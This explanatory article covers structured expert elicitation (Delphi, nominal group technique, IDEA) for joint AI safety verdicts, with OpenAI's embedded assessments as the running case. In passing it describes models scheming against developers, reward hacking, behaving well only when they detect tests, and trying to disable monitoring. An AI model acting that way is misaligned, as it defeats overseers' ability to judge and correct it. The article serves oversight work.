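# Delphi and other structured elicitation methods for joint judgments by AI overseers

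## Why is it hard for several AI overseers to combine their judgments?

Structured elicitation means collecting expert judgments by a fixed procedure and combining them, usually as numbers with stated uncertainty. It is meant for questions that matter now and that the available data cannot settle, such as whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to train, use or release. More than one body is now trying to answer that question. An overseer here is any body or expert charged with judging whether an AI system is safe enough, such as a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator, an auditing firm or a member of a scientific panel. A joint verdict is one decision or finding that several overseers issue together about the same system.

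### Four assessors at one company

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that staff from four outside organizations would examine its safety work from the inside. The four have quite different jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations (interpretability research); METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The first assessments concern alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use, according to passages of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives that lab's own terms.

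| Assessor | What it examines | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, evaluation results, flagged behaviors, monitoring systems, talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Model internals, read with Goodfire's own software |
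| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick) | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, safety documents |

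Apollo Research has the most elaborate brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors. Transluce has six weeks from early December and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

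NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that all four can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns along the way. These terms are looser than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external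 testing* (2025), under which the company had to approve an assessor's publications in writing.

They are also narrower than many researchers had expected. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. By December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Narrow scopes make it harder to combine judgments, because no single assessor sees enough to judge the whole system and anyone who wants an overall judgment has to assemble it from partial ones.

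OpenAI is not unusual. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists METR, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, as evaluators of a rival developer. OpenAI has also worked with the American and British government institutes for AI testing, CAISI and AISI. It has asked panels of biologists and other specialists to try out dangerous scenarios on its models and score the uplift, meaning how much using the AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. A government or company board that reads all of this must turn it into one decision, most likely informally in a meeting.

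### What an average gains, and what limits it

Overseers can combine their judgments only if they answer the same question. Suppose all four of OpenAI's assessors estimate what percentage of a model's subversion attempts the company's monitoring would catch. The true figure, which nobody knows, is 70%. Their estimates are 62%, 66%, 75% and 81%, and the equal-weight average is 71%.

The error of an average (the average minus the true value) equals the average of the individual errors. Here those errors are −8, −4, +5 and +11 points, which mostly cancel and leave an error of 1 point. Ignoring direction, the four assessors were off by 7 points on average, so averaging their estimates reduced the error without anyone having to know which assessor was best.

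Now suppose all four assessors had relied on the same tests, and those tests used unusually clumsy attempts at subversion, which are easy to catch. Each estimate rises by 12 points, to 74, 78, 87 and 93. The average is 83, an error of 13 points. Averaging does not remove the 12 points that all four estimates share. This tendency of panelists to be wrong in the same direction is called correlated error, and it limits how much error averaging can cancel.

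A short formula covers both cases. Let each of *n* estimates have an error that is zero on average and has standard deviation *s*, and let the errors of any two panelists have correlation *r*. One can think of each error as a shared part, identical for everyone, with variance *r s*², and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the private part by *n*. So

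variance of the average = *s*² [ *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* ].

If *s* = 10 points, *n* = 4 and the errors are independent (*r* = 0), the variance is 100/4 = 25 and the standard error (its square root) is 5 points. Four overseers together are then twice as precise as one. If *r* = 0.6 instead, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 70 and the standard error is about 8.4 points, so the four are only about as precise as one and a half independent overseers.

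Adding more overseers hardly helps. At *r* = 0.6, eight overseers reduce the standard error to 8.1 points, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to about 7.7. Halving the correlation to 0.3 while keeping four overseers reduces it to 6.9. A government with money for four more evaluators might do better to spend it on making sure the four it already has each see different evidence. The formula also assumes that errors are zero on average, so if the whole field tends to be too optimistic about monitoring, that bias adds to the error.

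Disagreement among panelists reflects only their private errors, not the errors they share. In the example above, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 19 points whether the average was good or bad. At *r* = 0.6, the four estimates would typically scatter with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. An analyst who assumed they were independent would divide by the square root of four and report a standard error of 3.2, when the true standard error is 8.4. Overseers may agree closely because their evidence is good or because they share the same evidence, and an analyst can't tell which from the estimates alone.

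Shared evidence raises *r* because a flaw in it misleads everyone who uses it in the same direction. At OpenAI, nearly all the evidence comes from one source. Apollo Research and METR both receive monitoring records, so if a monitor fails to flag some kind of misbehavior, neither will see it in those records. Transluce reviews OpenAI's tests, and Apollo Research receives their results. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside evaluators early access to its models along with selected evaluation results, to illustrate the improvements it was seeing. This was sensible help, but it also gave the evaluators a common starting point.

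The model itself can cause correlated errors among overseers. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI have studied together. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes an evaluation, every overseer who relies on its behavior in evaluations will be too reassured. The variety of the four scopes should help, because Goodfire's work on model internals could expose a problem that doesn't show up in transcripts, if the other overseers see its findings.

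### When one overseer reads another

Overseers' judgments can also become correlated when they read each other's conclusions. The simplest way this happens is through anchoring, which means staying too close to a number seen earlier, whether or not it is informative. An evaluator whose own evidence supports a 20% chance of serious failure might read a published estimate of 5% and settle on 10% without noticing its influence.

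An overseer herds when it moves toward what others have said because they said it, rather than because of their evidence. This can happen even when nobody has stated a number. Overseers have a reason to herd, because an overseer must defend alone any danger that only it reports, and it has less to explain if the others made the same mistake.

An information cascade can start even when everyone reasons well. In a cascade, people judge one after another, each seeing the earlier conclusions, until those conclusions outweigh what a newcomer privately knows. From then on, each new verdict repeats the earlier ones and adds no information.

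Suppose two evaluators assess the same system in turn. The first, whose verdicts are right four times in five, publishes "safe enough". The second has no initial leaning and reads that report before it forms a view. Its own tests, which are right two times in three and err independently of the first evaluator's, come out unfavorable. On those tests alone, it would have put the chance that the system is safe at 33%. Instead, it multiplies the first verdict's odds of 4 to 1 in favor by its own tests' odds of 1 to 2, gets 2 to 1, or 67%, and also publishes "safe enough". If its tests had been favorable, it would have reached 8 to 1, or 89%, and published the same verdict, so readers who have seen the first verdict learn nothing more about the system's safety from the second.

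The second evaluator made no mistake, but its verdict would have been the same whatever its tests had found. A minister who counts two favorable reports has therefore learned the result of only one investigation, and cannot see that the second evaluator's tests were unfavorable. Publishing a probability would have preserved some of that information, since 67% is a weaker endorsement than 89%, and the evaluator could have preserved all of it by writing down an estimate before reading the first report.

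The second evaluator could protect itself by studying the first one's evidence and weighing it afresh, but in AI oversight that is often impossible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion on that evidence especially useful. An outside evaluator can't form one from the report, because the evidence needed to check METR's conclusions is missing.

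The assessment schedule at OpenAI makes this kind of influence likely. Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of January 2027. Apollo Research announced its four months in mid-November and plans two reports, so its team may well still be working when Transluce publishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and delays of different lengths would spread the reports out further. Some of the other three assessors will read whichever report comes out first.

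### Evidence or independence

Keeping overseers apart until all have finished and then averaging their estimates protects their independence, but it wastes most of what they know. For example, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception miss a whole class of behavior, Apollo Research needs to know that before judging whether strong tests bring out subversion. If the four overseers make their estimates without sharing the finding, averaging gives it at most a quarter of the weight, even though it might be a reason for all four to change their minds.

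The opposite approach is to have the panel discuss the question together. Discussion spreads evidence and lets people discover that they have been answering different questions. It also risks swaying them toward the first number spoken, or toward the view of whoever is senior or merely confident. The panel may end up better informed, but with more correlated judgments. Whether the gain exceeds the loss depends on how much evidence was unshared beforehand and on how the discussion went.

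Contracts may also bar AI overseers from sharing their findings with each other. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 count an assessor's own work product as confidential and forbid the assessor to disclose it to others. Under a clause like that, two assessors of the same company could not compare results without the company's permission. They could still read each other's published conclusions, and would be influenced by them without seeing the underlying evidence.

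Structured elicitation tries to keep the benefit of discussion while preserving more of the panelists' independence, mainly by fixing the order of events. Each panelist first makes an estimate in private. A facilitator, a neutral person or team who runs the procedure and gives no estimates, then controls an exchange of estimates, reasons or both. Finally, each panelist judges again in private and may keep or change the first estimate. The first estimates stay on record, so anyone can later see who changed their estimate, by how much, and after hearing what. Delphi, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol are three established methods that build on this sequence.

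## How do Delphi and the nominal group technique work?

In Delphi, each member of a panel submits estimates for the same questions in at least two rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator sends the panelists feedback, usually an anonymous summary of everyone's estimates and reasons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the method around 1950 for forecasting, and its name comes from the Greek oracle. The nominal group technique, which dates from the early 1970s, brings the panel together in one meeting and usually produces a ranked list.

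### Seven experts and a secret question

In a RAND study completed in 1951, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. After further questionnaires, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest was about twice the lowest, down from 100 times.

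RAND's *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* describes a study, kept secret for ten years, from a series of experiments that RAND called "Project Delphi". The journal version, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), gives the aim as the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. The researchers alternated detailed questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback", so panelists learned of each other's views only through the researchers. In a passage quoted by the wiki Sustainability Methods, Dalkey and Helmer warned that people who confront each other directly tend to form hasty views, defend a position once they have taken it, or give in to a persuasive speaker.

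The experiment showed that experts who never met could bring their estimates much closer together. Nobody could check the answer, so it was unclear whether the estimates had moved toward the right number. RAND had also tried combining experts' tips on horse races, where anyone could check the results within a day. The panel's agreement did not settle the matter for the military services, as the Air Force, which had long-range bombers, welcomed the report and the Navy rejected it.

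### Running a Delphi study

The procedure is now fairly standard. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 40 studies that their team has run. It advises keeping the study's researchers off the panel to avoid bias.

**Choosing the panel.** The facilitator picks panelists for what they know rather than at random. Helmer thought extreme specialists made poor panelists and preferred people with a broader view. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that credentials and recommendations from colleagues do not predict who will judge uncertain facts well, so it recommends variety in knowledge and background. It also reports that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly robust equal-weight average. With fewer than five, one extreme estimate can distort the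 result, and beyond twelve each additional person adds little.

If each of the four organizations embedded as assessors at OpenAI had one seat, the panel would have four members. Each organization could send three people instead, but colleagues' errors are likely to be correlated, so the twelve would provide less information than twelve independent panelists.

Some panelists will leave. Khodyakov and colleagues write that losing half or more of them is not rare, and they suggest recruiting extra people and keeping the questionnaire short. The facilitator also needs to record who left, because if the most worried panelists drop out, the group's estimate becomes more reassuring even though nobody has changed their mind.

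**Wording the question.** A panel can only estimate something that has an answer, at least in principle. "Is the monitoring good enough?" has no such answer because it mixes a fact about the monitors with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A better question would be "If this model tried to disable its monitoring 100 times during internal use, how many attempts would the current monitors flag within a day?" Asking for a number also avoids misunderstandings about words. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation*, point out that "very unlikely" could mean a probability of 10% or 30%, and that most people reason better about "3 in 100" than about "0.03".

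Before the first round, the facilitator tests the questions on a few people similar to the panelists and often sends the panel a summary of the known evidence. The summary saves time and gives everyone a common baseline, but it can also make the panelists' errors more correlated, especially if the developer chose its contents. Where panelists can access the raw evidence, the facilitator could send a list of that evidence instead and leave the interpretation to them.

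**First estimates.** Each panelist answers privately and gives reasons. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against offering "I do not know" as an answer, because panelists can start with a best guess and improve it later. They also mention letting panelists skip questions and reporting how many answered. That seems better for AI overseers whose access differs as much as it does at OpenAI. Otherwise, a guess from an evaluator who has never seen the monitoring records would count as much as an estimate from someone who has studied them for months.

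**Feedback and revision.** The facilitator sends each panelist a report with that panelist's own answer, the group's median (the middle estimate), a measure of spread and the reasons people gave. The measure of spread is often the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires in which panelists outside the interquartile range had to defend or reconsider their estimates. About half of any panel falls outside that range, and those panelists can avoid extra work by moving toward the middle. Asking everyone for reasons would remove that incentive.

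Panelists then answer again. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers in RAND's experiments shrank from round to round, mostly between the first and second. Published studies have two to seven rounds, and most have two or three.

The group's final figure is usually the mean or median of the last round's estimates, which can differ widely when probabilities are small. Suppose five overseers put the chance of a serious failure at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 9.6%. The facilitator could also convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product) and convert back, which gives about 3.7%. The median limits the influence of a careless or manipulative panelist, but also that of a panelist who has found something the others missed. The facilitator should choose the statistic before seeing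 the estimates and publish all five with the result. Khodyakov and colleagues add that giving more weight to panelists who feel more confident makes the result less accurate.

### When to stop

A Delphi study can end after a fixed number of rounds, when the panelists agree, or when their answers stop changing. The last two rules can lead to different verdicts. Suppose eight panelists answer the question about 100 attempts to disable monitoring, and the facilitator has decided to count them as agreeing once the interquartile range of their estimates is 10 or less. The estimates below are invented.

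| Round | Estimates of attempts flagged | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 65 | 45 to 85 |
| 2 | 40, 45, 45, 50, 80, 80, 85, 90 | 65 | 45 to 82.5 |
| 3 | 40, 45, 45, 50, 80, 80, 85, 85 | 65 | 45 to 82.5 |
| 4 | 75, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85 | 80 | 75 to 85 |

The answers are stable after round 3, since only one panelist has moved, by 5 attempts. But the panelists have split into two camps, and the median of 65 is at least 15 away from every panelist's estimate. A facilitator who stops here would report both camps and try to find out what divides them. For example, four panelists may know of a kind of activity that the monitors don't cover.

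A facilitator who insists on agreement sends out a fourth questionnaire. Two of the four pessimists lose patience and leave. The other two move to 75, mainly to get the process over with. The interquartile range is now 10, so the panel officially agrees on 80, although nobody has produced new evidence. Khodyakov and colleagues call this forced consensus and generally advise against using agreement as the stopping rule. They prefer to fix the number of rounds in advance, so that a study can end with disagreement on record. For a joint safety verdict, that record may be the most useful result, because a board can use it to decide which question to investigate before release.

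Facilitators who end the rounds once answers are stable have to define "stable" beforehand. One common definition is that two successive rounds do not differ significantly, but in a panel of eight, a statistical test would miss many real changes. A limit on how far any panelist's answer moves between rounds would be easier to defend. Even then, answers may have stopped changing because panelists are tired.

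Real-time Delphi replaces rounds with continuously updated feedback. Each panelist enters an estimate online, sees how it compares with the median and spread so far, reads the comments, and can return to revise the estimate as often as they like. Khodyakov and colleagues report that the results resemble those of ordinary Delphi and that fewer people may drop out. But the first panelists to arrive must either wait or look at a simulated group response, and those who log in at different times see different feedback, which makes it harder to work out later who influenced whom.

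### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND published a severe critique of its own method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people. He found that it fell short of nearly all of them, including those for sampling, reliability and validity. He also found that experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers in many cases, that questions were vague, and that panelists made snap judgments on complex issues. He called the agreement that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

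His most serious objection was that Delphi's accuracy would remain suspect as long as nobody checked its estimates against independently verifiable facts. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound. He acknowledged that he had not read all the applied studies, so his claim that most Delphi results were probably unreliable was "suggested, but not proven". He also acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with rival forecasting methods, so he could not say whether a committee would do better.

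Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested mostly on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. A later review, *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, replied more specifically that laboratory studies of Delphi often differed from the method as its inventors conceived it and failed to control factors such as the panelists' relative expertise. Poor results in those studies were therefore weak evidence about a well-run panel of experts. The same argument weakens the evidence in Delphi's favor, such as the student experiments in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969).

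Some of Sackman's complaints have practical remedies. Facilitators can write clearer questions and define in advance what counts as agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues concede that results are hard to reproduce and depend on who sits on the panel. They recommend randomly assigning panelists to at least two panels that follow the same procedure. If two panels of AI overseers gave very different answers, a government would know not to rely on either. Agreement between them would be less informative, since both might have used the same flawed tests.

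Delphi's popularity doesn't resolve Sackman's criticism. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counts 19,831 articles from the method's first 60 years, more than 80% of them published since 2010 and nearly two-thirds in medical journals. Only 3.2% describe, examine or give guidance on the method itself. Sackman's demand for outside checks remains reasonable, and AI overseers could meet part of it. A panel could estimate how many planted sabotage attempts a company's monitors will catch, and a separate team could then plant some and count how many are caught. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked this way.

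### The nominal group technique

Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique for meetings in which people first have to work out what the possibilities are. For much of the session the participants are a group in name only, since they sit together but work alone. (Experimenters also use "nominal group" for something else, a set of people who never interact and whose answers the researcher simply averages.)

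Suppose five overseers want to know which hazards to examine before a company releases a new model. In the steps that Wintle and colleagues give, the facilitator first puts the question to the group, and everyone silently writes down ideas. The participants take turns presenting their ideas, and the facilitator records each one without allowing discussion. The group then clarifies what each item on the list means. Anyone may explain an item, so the person who proposed it doesn't have to defend it. Finally, the facilitator explains how to prioritize the items, and each participant scores or ranks them privately. The highest-rated item is usually the group's answer.

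People in meetings tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one or two of them know. The silent start and the turn-taking help with this because an overseer who has found an unusual hazard gets it onto the list before the group focuses on familiar ones.

In this invented vote, each of the five overseers, A to E, gives 4 points to the most important hazard and 1 to the least important.

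| Hazard | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model that monitors miss | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Help with building a biological weapon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Alerts that nobody reads at night | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Missed sabotage wins on points, 17 to 14. If the group had counted only first choices, biological weapons would have won by three votes to two. Either rule is acceptable, but the facilitator has to announce one before the vote, or somebody may pick the rule that gives the answer they prefer. D and E ranked biological weapons last, while the other three ranked them first. D and E may have seen strong test results for the model's safeguards. If so, the group should hear about those results and vote again.

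The ranking doesn't show how large any of these dangers is. The overseers could have cast the same votes about four trivial dangers or four catastrophic ones. A company's board could use the list to decide what to investigate first, but not whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Choosing between them

| | Delphi | Nominal group technique |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panelists do not know who gave which answer | Everyone sees who presents each idea, but votes are private |
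| Contact | Written comments, through the facilitator | Face to face, with a structured discussion |
| Time | Usually weeks or months | One meeting |
| Usual product | An estimate with a spread and reasons | A ranked list |

Delphi is the better choice for estimating a probability or a quantity, such as the share of sabotage attempts that monitors would catch. Panelists have time to examine evidence between rounds, and nobody has to change an estimate in front of colleagues. According to *Qualitative Research: Consensus methods for medical and health services research*, Delphi can also reach many experts cheaply with few geographical limits, which would help if the overseers are in different countries. The nominal group technique suits the earlier task of listing hazards and deciding which to study first.

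The choice of method may depend on the time available. Khodyakov and colleagues report that a Delphi round usually stays open for one to eight weeks and that three to six weeks should be enough to analyze the answers and prepare individual reports, so three rounds with two intervals between them take 9 to 36 weeks. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks. RAND's online platform, ExpertLens, prepares the reports automatically and usually finishes within four weeks, so it might just fit into an assessment of that length.

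Participants tend to prefer methods in which they meet. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in which 227 people took part in different kinds of groups. Participants were much more satisfied with the nominal group technique than with Delphi, although the two differed little in accuracy. Satisfaction could still matter for AI overseers, because each would have to defend the joint verdict in public.

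Delphi's anonymity is also weaker when the panel is small and its members have different jobs. At OpenAI, a comment about a model's internal computations would almost certainly come from Goodfire. The facilitator could paraphrase such comments, but removing every clue to the author might also remove the evidence. ExpertLens can label panelists by type of expertise instead of by name. In a 2019 evaluation, panelists on a mixed panel of this kind wanted to know more about one another to help them interpret the answers. But if the panel includes only one interpretability lab, a label such as "interpretability" would identify it.

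Overseers could also use both methods in turn. They might meet for a day to list hazards and choose the most important, then use Delphi to estimate the probability of each. Another common compromise, which health researchers call modified Delphi, puts a moderated meeting between two rounds of private ratings. It usually has 9 to 18 panelists, who mainly discuss the items they disagreed on in the first round. They give up some anonymity but can question each other directly.

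## How does the IDEA protocol work?

IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Panelists estimate a quantity privately, see the group's anonymized estimates, discuss them as a group and estimate again privately. An analyst then combines the second set of estimates with a formula. The private rounds and anonymous feedback come from Delphi. The discussion comes from facilitated meetings, where experts question each other directly. The formula comes from mathematical pooling, which produces the group's answer without negotiation.

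The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity, such as keeping out invasive pests and diseases. Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament started in 2011 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 panelists and allow two to six weeks for up to 30 questions. Researchers have since used IDEA to estimate AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, used it with nine cybersecurity experts.

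### From the first estimate to the second

The panel first meets, usually by video or telephone, to go through the questions and check that everyone understands them. Panelists then investigate on their own. They may consult anyone except each other, and they send in their first estimates under codenames.

Practitioners differ on how much evidence to give experts before the first round. Hemming and colleagues hold background material back until after that round, because people can anchor even on irrelevant numbers in it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), written for people who run clinical trials for rare diseases, advises sending a dossier of evidence beforehand to save time in the workshop. Holding it back seems safer for AI overseers who already have their own evidence, since a dossier from the developer could make their errors more correlated.

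After the first round, the analyst sends everyone a graph of all the estimates, labeled by codename, with the group average. The facilitator picks out estimates that differ sharply and asks what could make the true number that high or that low. Panelists use the discussion to clear up wording, test each other's reasoning and share evidence. The panel doesn't aim for consensus, and a panelist who remains unconvinced keeps the original estimate.

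Ambiguous wording can cause large disagreements. Suppose overseers estimate how many of 100 attempts to disable monitoring would get past a company's monitors. One overseer counts an attempt as caught once the monitor logs it, and another counts it only if a person reads the alert. Their estimates could differ by 40 even if they agree on every fact. The facilitator would then rewrite the question before the second round.

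Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with an estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every panelist but one put it at 0.5 or less, and the remaining estimate was high enough to raise the mean to 10.16. Only three panelists changed their estimates after the discussion, but the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Taking the median would have removed most of the first-round error without discussion, but the panel had to talk to find out whether the panelist with the outlying estimate had a good reason for it.

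Jiang and colleagues found that 15 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities. They also let busy doctors choose among three video workshops, which makes recruitment easier but means that different panelists hear different arguments. If AI overseers were split up this way and the one with the most important finding attended the first workshop, the later groups would make their estimates without the finding unless the facilitator passed it on.

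IDEA ends after the second round, so a facilitator can't keep adding rounds until the dissenters give in, as can happen in Delphi.

### The four-step question

For a quantity, each panelist answers four questions in a fixed order. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, give the standard wording, which for the monitoring example becomes:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of missed attempts?
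2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the interval from lowest to highest will contain the true number?

The best estimate comes third because people who state it first tend to anchor on it and choose bounds too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about evidence for very low and very high values. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage them from answering 0 and 100, a range that is certain to contain the truth but is uninformative.

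Panelists choose their own confidence level, usually between 50% and 100%. A level below 50% would imply that the truth probably lies outside the interval, which is rarely what people mean. The analyst later converts all the intervals to one level. In an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, on which the protocol draws, people were less overconfident with this method than when everyone was asked for an interval at a fixed level, such as 80%.

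For the probability of a single event, such as a serious sabotage incident at a company next year, IDEA uses a shorter form. The panelist gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest and the best estimate, but no confidence level, because that would be a probability about a probability. The bounds are hard to interpret because the outcome can't show whether they were right. If an overseer puts the chance between 2% and 10%, the interval could be right or wrong whether or not the incident happens. Hanea and colleagues therefore recommend asking for bounds to provoke thought, but using only the best estimate in later calculations. They add that nobody has properly tested whether asking for bounds improves the best estimate.

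A regulator would lose useful information this way, because the range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Where possible, the facilitator should ask about a frequency instead, such as the number of attempts missed out of 100. Then the four-step form applies and the interval has a clear meaning.

### Putting the intervals on one scale

One panelist's 60% interval and another's 90% interval aren't comparable, so the analyst rescales both, usually to 80% or 90%. Let *B* be the best estimate, *L* and *U* the lowest and highest values, *C* the panelist's stated confidence and *S* the common level. Then

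new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

For example, an overseer might give a best estimate of 10 missed attempts, with a range from 5 to 20 and 60% confidence. For an 80% interval, *S*/*C* is 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower bound moves from 5 below the best estimate to about 6.7 below it, and the upper bound moves from 10 above to about 13.3 above. The new interval runs from about 3.3 to 23.3. When the formula gives an impossible value, such as a negative number of attempts, the analyst cuts the interval off at the limit of what is possible.

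The calculation assumes that the distance from the best estimate to each bound grows in proportion to confidence. This is exactly true only if the panelist spreads probability evenly on each side of the best estimate, out to a hard limit. This overseer would have to consider values below 1.7 or above 26.7 impossible, and few people's beliefs have such hard limits. If the overseer's uncertainty tailed off like a bell curve, each bound's distance from the best estimate would have to be multiplied by 1.52, which gives 2.4 to 25.2. The discrepancy is larger at 90%, where the standard formula gives 2.5 to 25 and the bell curve gives 0.2 to 29.5. The formula therefore makes panelists who state low confidence look more certain than they are. It makes someone who states 95% look less certain, because it shrinks their interval too little.

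Hemming and colleagues defend the formula in their practical guide as simple and easy to explain. They report that more complex methods hardly change the graphs, and panelists can correct a misleading interval in the second round. These are good reasons to use the formula for the discussion, but weaker reasons to use it for the final result, because the second-round answers go through the same formula and nobody estimates again afterward. A safety decision may well depend on the upper bound, so the analyst should at least ask each panelist to confirm the final rescaled interval.

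### Combining the second-round answers

Most users of IDEA then average the lower bounds, the best estimates and the upper bounds separately, giving each person equal weight. In this invented example, four overseers have finished their second round.

| Overseer | Lowest, best, highest | Confidence | Rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 20 | 60% | 3.3, 10, 23.3 |
| B | 2, 4, 10 | 80% | 2, 4, 10 |
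| C | 10, 20, 40 | 50% | 4, 20, 52 |
| D | 1, 6, 12 | 90% | 1.6, 6, 11.3 |
| Average | | | 2.7, 10, 24.2 |

The group's answer is 10 missed attempts, with an 80% interval from 2.7 to 24.2. The averaged interval doesn't show that overseer C's upper bound is 52, so the guide advises publishing every panelist's second-round estimates alongside the average.

Averaging the bounds makes the group's interval as wide as the average panelist's, however much the panelists disagree. Suppose one overseer's 80% interval is 10 to 20 and another's is 60 to 70. Averaging the bounds gives 35 to 45, a range that both consider unlikely. The analyst can instead use linear pooling, which turns each panelist's answers into a probability distribution and averages the distributions. The pooled distribution would have two humps, and its 80% interval would run from a little above 10 to a little below 70. This interval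 is less precise, but it reflects the overseers' disagreement.

The difference also appears in real data. In their weighting study, Hemming and colleagues reanalyzed the answers that 58 people in eight groups gave to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. For the median group, the 90% intervals from averaged bounds contained the truth 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the other methods, including equal-weight linear pooling. Averaged bounds gave narrower intervals, but for a release decision, a narrow interval that misses the truth too often is probably worse than a wide one. AI overseers therefore have good reason to pool distributions.

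### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a careless panelist as much influence as a careful one. The best-known method of weighting panelists by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Before the real questions, panelists answer usually 10 to 15 seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the panelists don't know. For every question, each panelist gives a 5th percentile (a number with a 5% chance of being above the truth), a median and a 95th percentile. Panelists normally don't discuss their estimates as a group.

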